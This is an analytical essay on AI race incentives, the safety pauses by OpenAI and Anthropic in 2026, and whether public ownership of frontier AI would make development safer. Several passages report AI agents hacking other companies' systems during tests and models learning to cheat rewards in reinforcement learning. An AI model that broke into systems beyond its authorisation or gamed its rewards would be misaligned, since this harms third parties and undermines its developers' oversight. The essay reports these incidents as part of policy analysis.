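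Fudenberg and Koh find that a slow pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress. Suppose rivals see a new model only six months after a company builds it, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. If the rivals develop no faster than safety research, a company that secretly races could gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before they notice. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a new model.

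This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they use information only to decide how much safety to cut. Companies in the newer model can respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of a response discourages cheating. This is closer to how AI companies operate. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach an intermediate result for states. Learning about a rival's capability can make a race less dangerous if the gap turns out to be large, but much more dangerous if the gap is small. Overall, they find that states that can see each other's capabilities usually run less risk than states that know only their own.

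A secret national project could therefore make it easier to slow development within the US, because one manager could control the speed of all of it. But it could also make a slower pace harder to achieve with China, because Chinese officials would find it harder to tell whether that manager had kept a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they found that when the risk is high and companies can't observe each other well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

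Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give more support to merging. Companies in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed when more companies are racing. If the number of companies exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Companies can have reason to race to build AGI even if they would all prefer that nobody built it. Suppose winning is worth 10 if there is no disaster, a disaster is worth −100 to every company, and the chance of disaster is 20% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while a company that stays out as a rival wins can expect −20. Both are worse than the 0 each company would get if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each company would rather be the winner.

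They also find that extra resources can make a race safer when there are few companies, because each can invest in both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. This gives some support to the claim that a merged project could use its combined computing power for safety work.

A government could also enter the race without taking over the companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private rivals to be more cautious. In the model, a company slows down when it knows a competitor is moving slowly. But this works only if companies believe the public project will be cautious, which would be hard if the government had set it up to beat China.

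### What leaders say about winning

The congressional commission, Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all treated AI as a race with China in which the US must stay ahead. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman say gives China and Russia good reason to worry. Amodei now wants to slow frontier development, but he has no authority to promise China that the Pentagon won't use a lead in AI.

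Chinese statements are also mixed. Beijing has long wanted to lead the world in AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues report. But in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and human control. Katzke and Futerman consider such public statements a fairly weak form of commitment, because a leader who breaks one mainly loses credibility.

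Public statements are a poor way to estimate enmity, because politicians have reasons to sound tough at home and reasonable at a summit. But these statements affect how a rival would see a merger. Today Chinese officials can still believe that American companies want customers. If the US government, which talks about winning, owned the only American project, Chinese officials would probably find that project more threatening. This is a reason to expect a merger to raise enmity, though nobody can say by how much.

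Bessent wants a lead because he thinks Chinese models might be dangerous. If that is the main worry, American officials could also reduce the danger by helping Chinese labs with safety. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leading country shares some technical discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. They find that this can work without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described would be a very limited step in this direction, since China hasn't agreed to give up anything in return.

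### What the models leave out

These models usually treat a company or a country as one decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. The assumption of a single decision-maker matters more after a merger, because some of the competition moves inside the project.

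Suppose two teams in a merged project compete to have the government choose their model. One trails by 0.05 and has an enmity of 0.2 towards the other. By the earlier formula, the leading team can choose a safety level of at most 0.25, the same as before the merger. The two teams may feel less enmity than rival companies' teams would, but they may also be closer in ability. The merger helps only if someone in charge can set the same safety standard for both teams and check that they follow it.

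The basic model also leaves out any commercial reward for safety. If customers prefer safer systems, some of the money spent on precautions comes back as sales, which pay for more computing power. If this halves the amount by which precautions slow a company down, the highest safety level doubles from *D/e* to 2*D/e*, and separate companies in the example could reach 0.5 without a merger. A merger would remove the pressure to cut corners, but it would also remove this reward and the reputational reasons for doing safety work. The reward is probably much smaller for preventing rare disasters, because customers can't easily judge their risk.

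Leaders can also misjudge who is ahead, or by how much. If China's enmity were 0.6 and the American project led China by 0.3, but its leaders thought the lead was only 0.1, they would choose a safety level of 0.17 instead of 0.5. They would be taking a much larger risk than they needed to win.

Overestimating the lead does less damage in this model. If the real lead were 0.1 and the leaders thought it was 0.3, they would choose a safety level of 0.5. China could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.4, which is still safer than the 0.17 the US would have chosen if it had known its real lead. Few American officials would accept a Chinese win, and a project created to beat China would have strong reason to assume that its lead was small.

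## Whether companies hold back when safety costs them money

In the race models, a company cuts its precautions when a rival is close enough to overtake it. Amodei estimates that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so under these models they would take few precautions. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026. Both gave safety as the reason, but most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves.

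### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which it traced to its own AI agents. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it had also slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

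The August post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI meant to release next. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and sometimes it learns to cheat. Both OpenAI and Anthropic thought such training had contributed to their incidents. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved its research to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

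OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a tiny sum for a company worth $852 billion. The delays may have cost far more, but outsiders can't estimate that without knowing how OpenAI used the chips this idled.

OpenAI's new monitoring tools could make later pauses more likely. They alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the work stops automatically. A manager under pressure to finish a model then has to justify restarting the work, which is harder than letting it continue.

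In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents involving its agents. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the model had done badly in safety evaluations.

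OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is probably the best evidence of restraint from 2026. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and Anthropic had released a new version of Opus only six days earlier. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have had a strong reason to release its own model in response. Customers could also see that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6.1, although they couldn't see whether it still used the model internally.

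### Anthropic's pauses and its delay

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. It then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the time Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pauses.

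The public learned of them only on 31 August. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Some of Anthropic's own training may already have been on hold by then. The two pauses differed in scope, so the claim wasn't necessarily false, but anyone relying on it would have had a poor idea of what was happening inside the company.

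Anthropic's longest delay is to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

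A six-week delay matters a lot between close rivals, but less to the overall pace of progress. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* (2026). If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year and continued at double speed for the other 46, the year's progress would still be 77% greater than at the old speed. In practice, the delay stops only a small part of progress during those weeks, because other research continues.

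Anthropic gives up even less by voluntarily waiting 14 days before a new model helps to build its successors. If the new model makes research 50% faster than the old one did, the company loses seven days' worth of work at the old speed. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, it would lose 30 to 45 days' worth.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company gave up | What continued | Who could check |
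|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; more time on the largest run | Smaller runs and products | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic's August pause | Break-ins during tests | Some cyber tests; several weeks of riskier training | Other training and products | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | Further incidents | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products | Mainly OpenAI |
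| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor safety results | A planned release | Sales of earlier models | Customers, for the release only |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Sales and other research | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Amodei's own proposal for a law | Two weeks of help from each new model | Research with older models | Embedded evaluators |

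Anthropic's October prospectus may offer further evidence of the delay in pretraining. The prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, had already disclosed that Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. This is probably the same delay, at an earlier stage. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the claim is more credible there than in a blog post.

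Much of this restraint also protected the companies themselves. Stronger security keeps competitors from stealing a model, and an agent that breaks into another business exposes its developer to lawsuits. The 2026 pauses therefore show that companies will accept some delay to avoid harm that would also affect them. They are weaker evidence that companies would do the same when the harm would fall almost entirely on others.

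### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, used to commit the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. The new version includes a public list of safety goals, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company would see missing them as reflecting badly on itself but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic does commit to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

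The old pledge was less firm than it sounded because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy if competitors didn't make similar promises. It had also loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, by the time its models needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but without those detailed tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

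A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while the dangerous model is years away. Keeping the promise becomes expensive when the model is close, and by then the company may have rewritten it. Anthropic paused some work in August and delayed more in November, after it had dropped its general obligation to pause. So the policy change didn't stop it from being careful, but outsiders now have less to hold it to if it decides differently next time.

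### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and the $81.3 billion offering was the largest on record. Almost all the money went to Anthropic, which can spend it on computing, staff and other costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

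In a draft IPO prospectus that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customer usage and revenue, and that keeping up with the leading developers takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). By Anthropic's own count, safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week it sampled in July.

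Anthropic also expects large gains from using its models internally. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Since April, this internal use has been worth more at customer prices than Anthropic spends on staff, excluding pay in shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes the company telling investors that putting computing power into internal use was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Any delay before a new model starts work on its successor slows that development.

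In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. The steps Amodei announced a month later went somewhat further, though the 14-day wait is short enough to fit Mowshowitz's reading fairly well.

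Falling behind competitors does seem to hurt an AI company's revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He attributes the weaker result partly to customers disliking some of Anthropic's models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

Safety can cost money even without a delay. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would lower its sales. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

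### Paying for computers during a pause

Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power even if it goes unused. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in its draft prospectus, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Later estimates go as high as $807 billion, but they include spending that may never happen.

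If Anthropic paid the fixed 80% in equal instalments over ten years, it would owe about $41 billion a year, or $800 million a week. Leaving all those computers idle for six weeks would waste nearly $5 billion. Some of that money would go to Google, which sells competing models.

An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that these contracts and quarterly reporting to shareholders strongly discourage any pause. That is true of a complete halt, but the contracts discourage a delay in pretraining much less, because Anthropic can use the same computers to serve customers or do safety research in the meantime.

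A delay could cost a company more in lost growth than in idle machines. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. At that rate, if a six-week delay in pretraining postponed all growth by six weeks, annualised revenue would later be about $14 billion lower than otherwise. The actual loss should be much smaller, because Anthropic can keep winning customers with its existing models.

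Anthropic can afford this. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its flotation. A company with much less money might not have been able to do the same, even if its managers were just as worried.

### Who could overrule a delay

Public shareholders can't vote to cancel a safety delay at Anthropic because its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes through a special class of shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also appoint a majority of the board. Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares that generally carry no votes. Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or cloud services, so they would profit if it expanded faster.

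This structure protects a cautious founder from impatient investors, but it would also protect a reckless founder from shareholders who wanted the company to slow down. The trust is a partial check, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests with its public mission, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. But this requirement doesn't specify how much profit its directors should give up. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, so outsiders whom a model might harm cannot.

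The share price can still influence managers who don't fear a vote. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may need to sell more of them to buy computing power. So far investors haven't punished it for caution. They paid more than the initial price range after the prospectus disclosed a training delay, and the shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The price had fallen the week before, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

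OpenAI confidentially applied in June to list its shares, but by the end of September Altman had signalled that it wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were growing. Staying private spares the company pressure from public shareholders. It also means OpenAI hasn't had to publish a prospectus, so outsiders know less about its contracts and its reasons to hurry.

### What moved the companies

Incidents best explain the August pauses. Within weeks of the incidents, both companies stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, and they restarted most of it after improving their controls. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, which probably also mattered because OpenAI couldn't keep the problem quiet once the victim knew.

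Companies responded differently to similar incidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A rival that paused in those weeks had no reason to think Google would wait for it, though Google may have tested its new models thoroughly. Meta, whose Muse model had hacked another company during a test, held that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

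The prospect of new laws is harder to assess. Lawmakers were already discussing an AI Kill Switch Act in August, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, and in October the FTC formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety of its products. The Democratic victories in the midterms then made a safety law more likely. They may have influenced the timing of Amodei's essay, but they probably didn't cause the delay, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay on 26 October, eight days before the vote. Anthropic also knew from its experience in June that the government could shut down its models without a new law, which gave it a good reason to show caution before officials demanded it.

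Staff also put pressure on the companies. By mid-August, 1,224 employees of frontier labs had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Critics pointed out that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief. The pauses suggest that the critics were partly right, because companies can stop some work alone. But a long pause by one company could let another take the lead, which is the problem the letter addressed.

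OpenAI researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 may have had a more direct effect than the letter, because they came from people who knew the model and were about a single decision. Managers can ignore a general appeal more easily than a warning from a colleague who has seen the test results and might resign.

Competition for staff can also spread good practices. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures and has an interest in believing that his company improves the others, but the mechanism is plausible because top researchers are scarce.

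Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of rivals matching each other's safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets, but they hardly slow a company down, so the promise is much easier to match than a six-week delay. A company that matches a delay loses ground to every competitor that doesn't, including those in China.

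### No public laboratory to compare

None of this can settle whether a government would have held back more, because no state is known to run a frontier developer. A public laboratory wouldn't have needed a new model to satisfy customers or investors, so it might have paused for longer after the Hugging Face attack. But it might also have had orders to stay ahead of China. Officials could also have classified its safety test results, and the public might then never have learned of any reason to pause.

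The four companies also differed widely, though all were private. Google and Meta make most of their money from other businesses, so they could arguably have afforded a delay more easily than OpenAI. So investor ownership alone doesn't explain which companies slowed down. The views of a few founders and researchers may explain more, and a new owner could replace those people with others who are more careful or less so.

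## Whether public ownership makes operators more careful

There is no publicly owned frontier AI laboratory to study, so evidence about state ownership has to come from services that both governments and companies provide, such as prisons, hospitals and water supply. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) offers a model of why public and private owners might treat quality and safety differently.

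### Who keeps the savings

The model starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. A government can require a private prison to serve three meals a day, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and colleagues see this power as the essential difference between public and private ownership.

The person running the service can look for ways to improve quality or to cut costs, which usually lowers quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings. To get paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate with the government, the only customer, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for either change. The manager also has a weaker bargaining position, because the government can hire someone else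 and still use part of the idea.

Suppose a change saves *c*, does harm *b* and brings an improvement worth *q*. The rewards are then:

- private owner: *c* + *q*/2
- public manager: (*λ*/2) × (*c* − *b* + *q*)

Here *λ* is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing the manager. It runs from 0 for someone easy to replace to 1 for someone irreplaceable.

Suppose an AI laboratory could save 10 by skipping a security check, but this would cause 30 in expected harm to other people. A private owner skips the check and gains 10. A public manager has to ask the government, which refuses because it would be 20 worse off overall.

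Now suppose someone at the laboratory could invent a better way to monitor models, worth 20, with effort worth 5. The private owner would get half the value, or 10, and goes ahead. If *λ* is 0.4, the public manager would get only 4 and doesn't make the effort, so society misses a net gain of 15. Across both decisions, society loses 5 under private ownership and breaks even under public ownership.

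The second decision depends heavily on how easily the government could replace the manager. If *λ* were above 0.5, the manager would develop the method too. Top AI researchers are hard to replace. This should help a public laboratory, but only if it could reward them for individual ideas, which civil service pay rules make difficult.

### Does the bargain exist in AI?

In the security check example, the cut does more harm than it saves, which Hart and colleagues assume never happens, although they say that case would be easy to analyse. They also assume that the two sides strike a deal whenever both could gain from one, so the government would pay the owner to keep the check. The owner would want at least 10 and the government would pay up to 30, so splitting the difference gives a payment of 20. The owner would keep the check, but would earn more by threatening to skip it than by skipping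 it, and so would have an incentive to think of new threats.

A harmful cut therefore goes ahead only if the bargaining fails, as seems likely in AI. The model assumes that the government can see what the owner is doing, even if it couldn't prove it in court, but officials often don't know which checks a laboratory has skipped. Also, many of the people at risk live in other countries and have no one bargaining for them.

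The private owner's reward for improvements is also doubtful. In the model, the owner is rewarded because the government buys the service. An AI company sells mostly to businesses and consumers, who have little reason to pay for a precaution that protects strangers. If nobody pays for the monitoring method, the company's reward falls from 10 to zero and it won't develop the method either. A government that relies on private laboratories for new safety methods may have to buy those methods or require them.

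Hart and colleagues think private ownership suits weapons production, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation matters a lot. They lean towards public ownership for prisons, where contracts leave training and the use of force largely unspecified. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. But differences in reporting may explain some of that gap, and the private prison did better in a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico.

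Frontier AI is more like health care as the paper describes it. Cutting corners can do great damage, but new methods are also very valuable, and customers can't easily judge the quality of what they get. The paper gives no simple answer for health care, and its model doesn't settle the question for AI either.

The case for public ownership is clearer for anything that works as a weapon. If a private company owned a country's nuclear arsenal, it could demand a huge payment before letting the government use it in an emergency. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him at once, but if it suspects a company, it might have to wait until the company breaks its contract, which could be too late. This supports state control over the military use of an AI system, but it doesn't obviously support state ownership of the whole laboratory.

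### A government in a hurry

The analysis so far assumes that the government wants what is best for society, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who don't. Officials who take bribes tend to privatise too much, because they can demand larger bribes for a profitable contract than for a government job with no security. Politicians who want to reward public sector unions tend to privatise too little. Hart and colleagues don't consider a government racing another country.

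Its framework still helps with that case. Suppose that skipping the security check would also bring a new model forward by a month, and that officials value the month at 25. The total gain would then be 35 and the harm 30, so they would approve skipping the check. If they ignored harm to foreigners, they would approve it even if it saved much less time.

Hurry also discourages improvements. If hurried officials valued the monitoring method at 8 instead of 20, even an irreplaceable manager would get only 4 for inventing it, which is less than the effort it takes.

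Public ownership removes the owner's financial reason to cut corners, but it also leaves no private owner who can refuse a reckless government. If the government wanted to drop a safety check, a public manager who disagreed could only object or resign. A private owner might have skipped the check anyway, but if it wanted to keep the check, the government would have to persuade, pay or compel it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests how difficult that can be.

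### Who breaks the rules more often?

Public bodies don't seem to follow safety rules better than companies do. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared government-owned and private facilities that do similar work under the same US laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

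The analysis adjusted for state, year, earlier violations and local conditions such as poverty and unemployment. It also adjusted for facility characteristics, including size and, for water utilities, whether they used groundwater. The table gives the differences that remained after these adjustments.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
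| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule in a year | About 1 percentage point more likely, a 9% increase | Yes |
| High-priority violator under the Clean Air Act | About 1 percentage point more likely, a 20% increase | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 0.02 more per year, a 14% increase | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 0.18 more per year, a 29% increase | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
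| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so a 20% increase means about one more violator per hundred facilities.

The largest gap is in monitoring, which means taking water samples, analysing them properly and reporting problems on time. Konisky and Teodoro consider this a better test of management than health violations, since even a well-run utility may draw from a polluted river. Monitoring also most closely resembles what AI laws require of developers, which is mostly to test models and report incidents.

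Public operators may have harder jobs, because governments often run the services that no company wants, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports to the federal government under the Clean Air Act, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an earlier study of water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that that study's results include several differences and broadly agree with their own.

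These results seem to conflict with the model, in which a public manager has no reason to make a harmful cut. The likely explanation is that public managers have more trouble getting money for safety equipment. A company that has to install a filter can usually raise its prices, especially if its competitors need the filter too. The manager of a city water system has to ask politicians for the money, and they may not want to raise water bills before an election. The manager may therefore find it easier to go without the filter, even though he or she keeps none of the savings.

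Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a summary of the study, points out that privatisation is only one remedy. Governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Reactors that changed hands

Nuclear power provides a test of whether a stronger profit motive makes an operator careless. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors in the United States to independent producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any profit. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

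Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes over the same years at reactors the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends that affected both groups. She found that safety improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Other research she cites found that the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points at the same time.

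Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because shutdowns cost them so much. If a reactor earns $700,000 a day above its running costs, a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $21 million. Maintenance that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points would be worth $2.1 million to the owner, so spending $1 million on it would make sense. A utility that can recover its costs from customers has less to gain from the same maintenance.

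But the evidence that safety improved is fairly weak. Hausman's estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, nothing suggests that the sales made the reactors more dangerous day to day.

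Most reactors in both groups had private owners, so this is evidence about profit incentives and only weak evidence about state ownership. It also comes from an industry with a strong regulator. Hausman warns that her explanation depends on officials who can shut down an unsafe plant, and that the result might not hold under weaker rules. An AI company can keep earning money from its older models while a new one is offline, so the threat of a shutdown may deter it less.

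She also warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because there are no future profits to protect. An AI company close to bankruptcy could neglect safety work for the same reason.

### Why fines hurt an agency less

Companies dislike fines because their owners lose money and may replace the managers responsible. If a regulator fined a national AI project $100 million, the money would come from taxpayers and normally go back to the Treasury. The fine would be about 67 cents for each of 150 million taxpayers. Congress could then give the project the money back. If it didn't, the project might cut its testing budget to cover the fine.

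Regulators also hesitate to punish other parts of government. Konisky and Teodoro note that regulators may depend on an agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants. Nor can they credibly threaten to close an agency, since the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business. A punished agency can also appeal to politicians, often successfully. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court over the Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the environmental laws that had blocked it.

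The difference in how often regulators fine public and private operators probably matters less than how much their managers care about the fines. Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. A company with a 15% chance of being fined expects to lose $15 million if it skips the test, so it runs the test. A public laboratory whose chance was a fifth lower, at 12%, would expect a $12 million fine and would also have reason to run it. But if its managers cared about only a tenth of the fine because taxpayers would pay it, they would count only $1.2 million and skip the test.

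This creates a dilemma for people who want both strict regulation and public ownership. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay in which James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that supporters of more regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands. If the government ran AI development, the federal testing centre, with its $10 million budget, would have to discipline a project that the President had set up to beat China.

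### Suing the government

Lawsuits are also a weaker threat to a public laboratory. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent, which Congress gave for many injuries in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (2023) explains that such lawsuits deter people from causing harm as well as compensating victims.

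But the Act has large exceptions. The most important for AI covers decisions that involve judgement and policy considerations. The government isn't liable for these "whether or not the discretion involved be abused" (the Act, quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress wanted this exception to stop judges from second-guessing policy. Military personnel also can't sue over injuries connected with their service (Burrows, *Federal Tort Claims Act*, 2008), and the Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

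A public laboratory has a legal reason to keep its safety rules vague. Suppose the director of a national AI project weighs the risk against reports of Chinese progress and releases a model without a final test, and the model then shuts down a hospital. Patients who sued would probably lose, however bad the decision was, because it involved judgement about national policy. They would have a better chance if a rule had required the test and staff had ignored it, because the rule would have left staff no discretion.

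Courts still disagree about the limits of this exception, which was central to *Martin v. United States*, a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Even when victims win, the Treasury usually pays from a general fund, so the agency at fault may lose nothing from its own budget.

Governments sometimes protect private companies from lawsuits as well. According to the economist Anthony Heyes, the Price-Anderson Act has largely removed individual nuclear operators' liability for damage outside their plants. The Act does require insurance, which amounted to about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell studied the Act's effect on safety in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987). If Congress gave AI companies a similar deal, much of the legal difference between public and private laboratories would disappear.

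### From routine violations to a catastrophe

Few of these statistics directly measure the risk of disasters, which are too rare to compare. Suppose one group of 50 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster per reactor each year, and another group of 50 has twice that risk. Both groups would probably go 20 years without a disaster, with a chance of about 90% for the safer group and 82% for the other.

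Researchers therefore count smaller failures and assume that more of them means a higher risk of large ones. *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions*, a study of 101 American reactors, notes that companies may neglect rare disasters because the benefits of preventing them are hard to see, and that researchers have trouble seeing those benefits too. The assumption is reasonable where poor maintenance causes both small and large failures. It is less convincing for AI, because a laboratory could file every report on time and still release a model with a dangerous goal that no existing test can detect.

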